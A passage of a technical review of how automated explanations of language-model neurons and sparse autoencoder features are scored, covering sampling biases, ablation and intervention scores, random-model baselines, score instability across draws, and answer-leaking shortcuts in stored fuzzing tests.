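$$\frac{\gamma R}{\gamma R + (1-\gamma) f}$$

But this correction requires an accurate value for $f$, which is about 0.0009 in the "stop" example. A hundred random texts are too few to distinguish that from zero, so the correction removes the bias but leaves a very noisy estimate.

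### Neurons with known concepts

A good formula must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also compared the formulas on units with known concepts, most of them neurons in a model's final layer. Each of these neurons stands for one category in an image classifier, or one possible next token in GPT-2. The researchers scored every explanation against every neuron and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. They summarised the result as an AUPRC, which is 1 if all the correct pairs come first and close to 0 for guessing.

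Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 over ten settings. With top-and-random sampling, it fell to 0.66. The size of the drop depends on which wrong explanations are available:

| Setting | Correlation | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |
| ImageNet, with broader categories added | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 common tokens | 0.99 | 0.67 |
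| GPT-2 XL, 500 common tokens | 0.999 | 0.77 |

When the only possible explanations are the 1,000 ImageNet categories, top-and-random sampling barely lowers the score, because a wrong category such as "flamingo" does not fit a dog neuron's strongest images. When broader categories are available, some wrong explanations do fit those images, and the sampling halves the score. Explainers that write free text can always choose a broader description, so their situation is closer to the second row than the first.

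The ranking among the good formulas is less certain. AUPRC did better than correlation in all three settings where a model, rather than the dataset, supplied the labels. Those settings are closer to automated grading, where the labels also come from a model and contain its mistakes. Cosine similarity came second overall, but its result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons, a change unrelated to what the neurons respond to. They also caution that hidden units may differ systematically from the final-layer neurons in this comparison.

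### Why generated texts favour narrow explanations

Generative scores have the opposite bias. A model writes texts that fit the explanation, and these get the label 1. The comparison texts get the label 0, even though some of them may fit the explanation too, so the labels are incomplete, as in the Missing Labels Test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers therefore need a formula that missing labels hardly affect, such as the difference in average activation. But such a formula cannot detect that an explanation is too narrow.

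Suppose a model tests the explanation "dog" for the pet neuron by writing sentences about dogs and comparing them with sentences about tax law and the weather. The neuron activates only on the dog sentences. "Dog" then gets the same score as "pet" because the test includes no sentences about cats. If the neuron's activation is 10 for dogs and 6 for cats, "dog" scores higher, because its sentences average 10, while an equal mix of dog and cat sentences for "pet" averages 8.

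In one example from *SAEExplainer*, the website Neuronpedia described a feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. A narrower explanation, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, led to texts with high activations. For another feature, the explanation "third-person singular verbs" scored poorly, while one that named the word "Hates" in film titles scored well. The low scores for the broad explanations were justified. But the narrow explanations may still be incomplete, because texts about Dart, for example, don't test whether the feature also activates on something else.

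Testing an explanation on generated texts can also fail to reveal that it is too broad. EleutherAI notes that a model asked to write texts for "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop". The feature would then activate on all of them, and the explanation would appear perfectly precise.

### When the feature misses part of its own concept

Sometimes rewording the explanation would not help. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without writing any explanations. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of those that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity. It corresponds to the precision of an ideal explanation, one that covers exactly the texts that resemble the feature's own examples.

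They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an SAEBench score of at least 0.9 (at least 13 correct verdicts out of 14), 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. So about 6% of the features that scored highest on the usual measure failed to activate on at least half of the texts that seemed to fit them.

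A poor writing model could produce the same result, so the researchers had people compare 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so poor writing probably did not cause the failures. The 6% applies only to features that were suitable for the test. The researchers had excluded almost four-fifths of their original sample because those features were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

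One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because the autoencoder has a separate feature for algebra, and using one feature instead of two makes the result sparser. The explanation "mathematics" then fits every text that activates the feature, even though the feature misses some texts about mathematics. If a feature for "harmful requests" has the same gap, someone who relies on it to flag all harmful requests will miss some. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider, whereas SAEBench scores tend to rise with width.

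### Harder test items and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to test explanations on many more random texts, but this is expensive. If false matches occur in one text in 1,000, a grader has to read 10,000 texts to see ten of them. Doing this for 100,000 features would cost about $59,000 at the Llama 70B price for detection. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" when GPT-4 does the simulation.

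That study also used a kind of explanation that needs much less computation, made of short token patterns with gaps that any token can fill. The software starts from a text that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which tokens in that ending are replaceable. Because a program can match these patterns against any amount of text without a language model, measuring precision takes almost no computation. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The method can describe "don't stop" but not "sarcastic praise", so it can't replace explanations in plain language.

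When people do the labelling, importance sampling cuts the cost from about $600 per explanation to a few dollars. It avoids the bias of top-and-random sampling by giving the oversampled inputs less weight. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, without a cheap model to guide the sampling, choosing inputs by the unit's activation alone still beats random sampling, but by a smaller margin.

Another option is to measure precision on texts written for the test and recall on stored texts, as Huang and colleagues did. Twenty texts of each kind give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.11 for a proportion near 0.5, but they can reveal a precision of 0.1 that hundreds of random texts would miss.

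Many researchers instead replace some of the random inactive texts with hard negatives, inactive texts that resemble activating ones. For the "stop" feature, these could be sentences about bus stops. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, consider overly broad explanations a general weakness of automated methods and choose negative sentences that resemble activating ones. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats each description as a hypothesis to test on new activating texts and hard negatives.

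Hard negatives make broad explanations easier to detect, but they are far more common in the test than in ordinary text, so the score does not estimate precision in normal use. Their difficulty also varies between features. To address this, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the results separate. It tests each description on up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones, and separately on up to 50 inactive texts that activate a feature with a similar direction.

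McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, asks whether an explanation can distinguish a feature from its neighbours. In a published set of 722 features with expert-written explanations, 82% share their explanation with at least one other feature, and 101 are explained as "plural nouns". The experts' notes suggest that some of these 101 differ, for example by activating in algebra or in scientific texts. Detection cannot reveal this because it does not compare the explanation with another feature's activations.

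McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares each feature with the eight others most often active on the same texts, using four pairs of texts for each comparison. In each pair, one text activates only the feature being scored, and the other activates only the feature it is compared with. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader gives the first text the higher rating, so the explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another feature for plural nouns. By McCann's estimate, this takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. He also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same explanation, which needs no extra grading. That seems too harsh, because the 101 features come from 18 places in two different models, and if two of them respond to the same thing, giving them the same explanation is correct.

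Researchers can also have a model look for counterexamples of both kinds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does this for features that seem to respond to reasoning. A model proposes a pattern that the feature might detect, then writes texts that follow the pattern but contain no reasoning. If these activate the feature, "reasoning" is too narrow or wrong. The model also rephrases activating texts while preserving the reasoning. If the feature no longer activates, "reasoning" is too broad. The rephrasing has to suit the explanation, however. As the survey points out, a feature for a particular word may not activate once that word is replaced, so a feature for "stop" that doesn't activate on "halt" may still have a good explanation.

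## Why predicting activations does not show what a unit does

An explanation of OpenAI's full-stop neuron can have perfect precision and recall without showing whether the neuron helps the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. The neuron's input weights and the layers before it determine when it activates, but its effect also depends on its output weights and on how later layers use its output. Two neurons with the same input weights but different output weights would activate equally strongly on the same tokens, so the explanation "full stops" would get the same simulation, detection or fuzzing score for both.

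Features have the same problem. A feature's effect depends on its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which all the scores covered so far ignore.

### Putting predicted activations back into the model

Bills and colleagues did devise a score that involves the model's output. They run the subject model $m$ on a text $x$ three times: once unchanged, once with the simulator's predictions $s(x)$ in place of the activations of neuron $n$, and once with the neuron fixed at its average activation $\mu$. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the ablation score is

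$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two such sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, are from their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}$$

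The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the positions in a text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over texts. Suppose that fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.010, while using the predictions changes it by 0.004. The score is then $1 - 0.004/0.010 = 0.6$. It is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as fixing the neuron at its average does, and negative if they change it more.

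This score, unlike a correlation, gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's output. If a neuron also activates weakly on commas, with little effect on the output, an explanation that omits commas scores almost as high as one that includes them.

The ablation score still can't distinguish the two kinds of full-stop neuron. If the simulator predicts the activations perfectly, substituting its predictions leaves the output unchanged, so the score is 1 whatever the neuron does. The score gives more weight to inputs where the neuron has more effect, but it only tests a description of those inputs, not of the effect.

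Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard of the two methods, but the OpenAI team mostly used correlation because ablation took much more computation. Ablation requires two extra runs of the subject model per test text for each neuron. With ten texts for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, that comes to about 6.1 million runs. Correlation uses activations the team had already recorded. The team found correlation a reasonable proxy for the ablation score but, as with their preference data, this might not hold for explanations selected for high correlations.

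### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons carry the information that their explanations mention. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with the following year. To test a neuron with the explanation "years", a researcher would take three steps:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
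2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, this neuron alone does not determine the year that the model uses.

Let $s$ be the input that supplies the activation $z$ and $b$ the input that receives it. If $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the run on $b$ with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ picks out the answer, then the swap succeeds when

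$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

The share of input pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Huang and colleagues used 12 tasks in their experiments on GPT-2 XL, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, personal names, time expressions and plurals. In one of the location tasks, the model completes "The capital of Canada is". If the swap brings in activations from a prompt about another country, the model should name that country's capital. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, built from at least 30 words or phrases that the model handled correctly.

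Each concept had two tasks because neurons with the same explanation may have different functions. For example, a neuron in the first layer explained as "numerical values" might detect numbers, while one in a middle layer with the same explanation might compare them.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. They therefore also swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% to all of them, and compared three ways of choosing the group:

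- by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked the neurons to the concept;
- by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts;
- at random.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations did about as well as choosing them at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there it did far worse than choosing by activations. The explanations would therefore be of little help to a researcher deciding which neurons to edit.

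A neuron's activations can still be a good guide to its effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The explanations probably failed partly because they described the activations badly, since even the highest-scoring ones had low precision and recall. The test does not show how much of the failure came from these errors and how much came from accurate explanations of neurons with little effect.

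A failed swap is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the neuron may matter in a task nobody has tried. For example, if the model uses a full-stop neuron to count sentences, a swap in a test about capital letters would show no effect.

### Explaining the effect itself

Paulo and colleagues wrote separate explanations of how features affect the output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. That effect is much easier to describe than when the feature activates. The feature has no simple explanation in terms of its inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6. It activates where words about reputation are likely to come next, and describing all such places would require an account of how the model predicts those words.

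To explain an effect, Paulo and colleagues increase the feature's activation at the end of ten prompts and show Llama 3.1 8B the tokens whose probabilities rise most. Llama then writes a short description, such as "numbers". To score the description, they use 30 other prompts. The subject model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once with the increase and once without, and Llama computes how probable the description is after each continuation. If $z$ is the description, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ one without, the intervention score is

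$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

This score measures how much the intervention raises the probability of the explanation given the text, whereas surprisal scoring measures how probable a text is given the explanation. If the intervention triples the probability of "reputation" as a description of the text, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

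A strong enough intervention could force the model to repeat one word, and that effect would be very easy to describe. The researchers therefore adjust each intervention until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, and compare scores only between interventions of equal strength.

Descriptions of real features scored higher than descriptions of a random autoencoder's features, and higher than the same descriptions shuffled among the features. Scores were also higher in later layers, which are closer to the output. In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Fuzzing grades a description of a feature's inputs, while intervention scoring grades a description of its effect, so a feature can have a low fuzzing score even if its effect is easy to describe.

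### Testing both kinds of explanation

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of inputs and effects on the same units. Their simplest method, VocabProj, doesn't need any text. It takes the unit's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and treats it as if it came from the model's last layer:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

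LayerNorm rescales the direction, and the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one number per token in the model's vocabulary. The unit promotes tokens with high numbers and suppresses those with low numbers. GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. A second method, TokenChange, fixes the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

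One of their examples is a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war. Only the two descriptions together suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description in two ways. The input-based test is the pass-or-fail test on generated sentences that *SAEExplainer* also uses. For the output-based test, they amplify the unit while the subject model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeat this with two other units chosen at random, which gives three sets of 12 texts. GPT-4o mini must then pick the set that matches the description, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

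The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, for features of Gemma 2 2B and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Gemma features come from its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

| Source of the description | Gemma features, input | Gemma features, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
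| The same, best of several by simulation score | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three sources, one new description | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

For the Llama neurons, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input-based test 86% of the time, but did only 4 percentage points better than guessing on the output-based test. Choosing among several candidates by simulation score raised the input result by 4 points and the output result by 2, which is within the margin of error. VocabProj, which uses no activations, did better on the output-based test.

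Methods based on effects do not always score higher, however. For features of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output-based test 72% of the time, compared with 64% for VocabProj's. VocabProj and TokenChange also describe a unit through vocabulary tokens, so they may fail for a unit that tracks something like a token's position in the text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output-based test fairly noisy, and it may also score vague descriptions too highly. The two competing sets come from random units, so even a very broad description can match the right set best, much as testing on random texts rarely shows that "stop" is too broad. The test also holds the unit at an unusual activation on every token, so the unit's effects may differ from those in ordinary use.

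When both descriptions of a feature passed their tests, they often gave it different meanings. In a sample of 100 Gemma features, the researchers judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23%, VocabProj gave a more general version of the concept. The researchers found no clear relation between the two descriptions in the remaining 13%.

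Descriptions of a feature's effects can also help find inputs that activate it. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features listed as "dead", meaning that no text in a large collection had activated them. An explainer that relied on that collection would have had nothing to describe. The researchers then built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that VocabProj and TokenChange produced. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of those from another part of the layers. For most of the features activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

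### High scores without any training

If high explanation scores showed that an autoencoder had found what a model learned, an untrained model should score low. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on a normal version and several altered versions of each of several Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 features per autoencoder and to grade the explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

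The altered versions differ in what is random. Some keep the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens entering the model. The fuzzing scores below are AUROCs for the largest model, from PaperNotes' summary of the study.

| Version of the model | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 |
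| Pythia's own starting weights, before any training | 0.88 |
| Control: trained weights, new random embedding each time a token occurs | 0.50 |

In the second and third versions, the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. This matters because much larger or smaller weights could change how activations grow from layer to layer, regardless of what the model has learned.

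Only the control fell to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random versions and the trained model similarly well. The result was less clear in smaller models, with the random versions of Pythia-70M scoring relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. It is therefore not safe to assume that the score will make the same distinction in a large model.

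### Why random transformers score well

In the study's untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature's strongest activations are all on "trainers" and another's are all on "papers". These examples suggest that a random network can produce single-word features because it still represents each token consistently. Every occurrence of "papers" starts with the same embedding, and enough of that information survives the random layers for an autoencoder to pick it out. The grader then only has to check whether the marked word is "papers". The control removes this consistency by giving "papers" a different embedding each time.

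Heap and colleagues suggest two ways in which random layers might keep or create the sparse patterns that autoencoders look for. The first is that the patterns are already present in the text. Suppose that a token's embedding is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ has only a few non-zero entries and the columns of $D$ are directions for different concepts. Multiplying by a matrix $W$ of random weights gives

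$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so there is still a sparse pattern to recover. This argument covers only the linear part of a layer.

The other possibility is that random networks make their inputs sparser. In a test on artificial data, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse patterns and unstructured noise through a small random network. An autoencoder could represent either output fairly sparsely, and the difference between the two was much smaller than for the inputs. The researchers leave open which mechanism matters more in a full transformer.

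To look for differences that the average score hides, they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1. The measure uses only the strongest examples, the same ones given to the explainer.

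In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it stayed low, and features that activated on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, as one would expect of a feature for an idea that many different words can express. But entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, because a feature that activates on unrelated words also has high entropy. The control's features had high entropy and low scores.

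### What the scores do get right

The individual scores for the random transformers may still be correct. If a feature of an untrained network activates only on "papers", the explanation "the word 'papers'" is correct and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation, and that an autoencoder may describe it faithfully. A high score means that an explanation predicts activations well, but it doesn't show that training produced the pattern.

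This reply supports using the score to grade a single explanation, but not using a high average as evidence that an autoencoder has uncovered a model's learned computation. To draw that conclusion, researchers need to know what average the same procedure would produce on an untrained model. Heap and colleagues recommend making this comparison routinely.

Scores also depend on which network is random. When Paulo and colleagues used an untrained autoencoder on the trained Gemma 2 9B, its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with either their feature directions or their activation patterns constrained to random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, nearly as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones.

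The partly random autoencoders also matched the trained ones on causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. Tests of a unit's effects therefore need random baselines as much as tests of its activations do.

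## Noise and shortcuts in the test items

Every explanation score comes from a limited set of test items, often only a few dozen texts. Researchers choose these texts, cut them to length and, for some scores, mark tokens in them. These choices can change the scores a great deal. They can also give away the right answers, which lets a grader score well without reading the explanation.

### Scoring the same features again

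*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured the first problem by scoring the same features several times and changing one thing at a time. The features came from autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash graded every explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The researchers varied four things:

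- **Corpus:** the Pile (the collection of texts used to train the autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- **Sample:** five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest is the lasting difference between features, and the rest is the change in a feature's score from one run to the next:

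$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the features' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is $0.04/(0.04+0.01) = 0.8$. If they have a standard deviation of 0.4, the ICC falls to 0.2, and a single score is weak evidence of which features have better explanations. An ICC below 0.5 means that the unwanted variation is larger than the variation researchers want to measure.

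The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

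Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score. Drawing another ten texts from the same corpus changes both scores far more, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the simulation scores falls to about zero.

For example, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Comparing the explanations would not have revealed this variation.

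Unstable scores matter most to people who select individual features, such as the ten highest-scoring ones to inspect. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 239 features share 0.4 features on average. The top tens by simulation score from two different draws overlapped about that much (0.8 times the chance level for Pythia and 1.0 times for Apertus). For fuzzing on Pythia, the overlap was about six times the chance level, which is still only about two shared features out of ten. When only the wording changed, the top tens on Pythia shared about seven features for simulation and nine for detection.

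### How to read the near-zero figures

The paper interprets a negative ICC as rankings less consistent than chance. But a ratio of variances cannot truly be negative, so the estimate must be off. Liljequist and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. With few subjects, it can happen by chance. It can also happen when a whole round of measurements is too high or too low, because the simplest version of the ICC, which the researchers used for the draws, assumes that there are no such shifts. If $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the shifts, $\sigma_v^2$ the remaining noise and $k$ the number of rounds, this version estimates

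$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}$$

which is negative whenever the shifts are large enough.

The average simulation score across all Pythia features was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth. On Apertus, the same two draws averaged 0.46 and −0.13, and the other three draws ranked in the same order as on Pythia. Two unrelated sets of features are unlikely to move together by chance, so something in the procedure probably affected all of them. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every feature and so picked the same ranks from each list of 100 texts.

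A shift that affects all features equally does not change their order. Removing this shift, using the formula above and the published averages and standard deviations, gives an ICC of roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. These estimates agree with the top-ten lists, which a common shift cannot affect. Even after the correction, then, the simulation scores in this study contained little stable information about individual features.

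Averaging $m$ draws would divide the noise variance by $m$. Raising the ICC to 0.5 would take about eight draws if it started at 0.12, and more than 20 if it started at 0.04.

Some of the instability may be specific to this study, in which the simulator gives one number per text. In the original method, it predicts an activation for every token. A correlation over a handful of texts is much noisier than one over several hundred tokens, so the near-zero figures may not apply to the original method.

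The low ICC for fuzzing is probably also due to the grader's poor performance on the task. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to guessing, while Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.76 on Gemma. If the grader can barely do the task, scores hardly differ between features, and even a little noise produces a low ICC. The study marked tokens within activating texts, a version of the task that was also very hard for EleutherAI's graders, so the finding that fuzzing is unreliable may not hold for easier versions.

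The study used the same grader throughout. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training sparse autoencoders, compared two graders, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, on a test similar to SAEBench's. Their scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. Both graders belong to the same family, so less similar ones might agree less.

### Comparing autoencoders

Researchers often use average scores to decide which type of autoencoder is more interpretable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type of autoencoder and how much from the four choices above. Its main text and appendix give different percentages, but the type of autoencoder accounts for no more than 15% in either. In the appendix, it accounts for 2% to 3% of the variation in simulation scores.

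Average scores can still be useful for comparing autoencoders. Averaging over 250 features largely cancels the noise in individual scores, but it does not remove a shift common to all features. The three types of autoencoder for Pythia had average simulation scores of 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76, a much smaller range than the −0.12 to 0.52 seen across draws. If two research groups each test one autoencoder on one draw, the difference between their averages could come entirely from the draws.

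The three autoencoders also ranked differently depending on the score. The one with the lowest average simulation score had the highest average detection score, although by only 0.02.

### Features that belong to one kind of text

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences between the corpora rather than a fault in the measurement. For example, a feature that responds to legal citations should be easier to explain from court documents than from novels, so its score may correctly be higher on court documents.

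*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* accepts this exception but argues that it can't explain everything, because scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which it treats as two collections of general web text. The argument is reasonable, though the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so the two are not interchangeable. The random draws are stronger evidence of noise because they all came from the same corpus.

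The corpus can also change what a neuron appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before OpenAI introduced simulation scores. They looked at the ten sentences from each corpus that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters handling objects such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

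Each of these lists would have supported a confident explanation. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Patterns appeared in 82% of the lists for random directions in BERT's activation space, 80% of the lists for neurons, and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar in content, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. They also blame people's readiness to see patterns, and recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

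A score computed on the same corpus as the explanation does not protect against this. One Pythia feature in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* received these explanations and simulation scores:

| Corpus | Explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | products, services or technical processes | 0.81 |
| C4 | promotional text for businesses and products | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | disclosures, revelations or directives | 0.44 |
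| GitHub code | comments in assembly language | 0.74 |

A researcher who used only GitHub code would have obtained a high score for an explanation that left out products. For another feature, the explanations referred to bacteria and diseases on three corpora and to computer viruses on GitHub code, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. Together they suggest a broader concept of infection that no single corpus would have shown.

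### Answering without the explanation

Repeating a test on new draws cannot expose a shortcut present in every draw, and a grader that used the shortcut could get very stable scores. Chen looked for shortcuts like this by testing simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. If such a rule scores well, a grader's high score on the same items is not enough to show that it used the explanation.

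His main example comes from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing tests, where graders judged whether marked tokens fit an explanation. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored tests, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that do not. Two steps in preparing them give away the answer:

1. **Cropping.** The software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. In 91% of these texts, the strongest activation is therefore on the ninth token, the exact centre.
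2. **Marking.** In an activating text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, which nearly always includes the centre. In an inactive text, it marks randomly chosen positions. But it resets the random number generator each time, so it marks the same positions in every inactive text for a feature, and these almost never include the centre.

Suppose the feature responds to days of the week. In the activating texts, the ninth token is "Monday" or "Friday" and is marked, while in the inactive texts the marks are elsewhere. Someone who had never seen the explanation could answer "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model graders.

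The number of marks also reveals whether a text is activating. Inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts only 1.9. This is because the software bases the number for inactive texts on all active tokens, including weak ones that it leaves unmarked in activating texts. A rule that answers "no" whenever a text has the number of marks used for inactive texts scored 0.969.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia does not store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the code and had to infer which version the website had used. If he was wrong about the random seed, the marks in the inactive texts would be in other places. With positions drawn at random, the centre would have a mark in about a fifth of these texts, and the rule's balanced accuracy would fall to 0.880. That is still above the graders' average, but the rule would beat the grader in only 523 of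 the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The rule based on the number of marks does not depend on their positions.

The shortcuts take different forms in other software:

| Test items | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the centre has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
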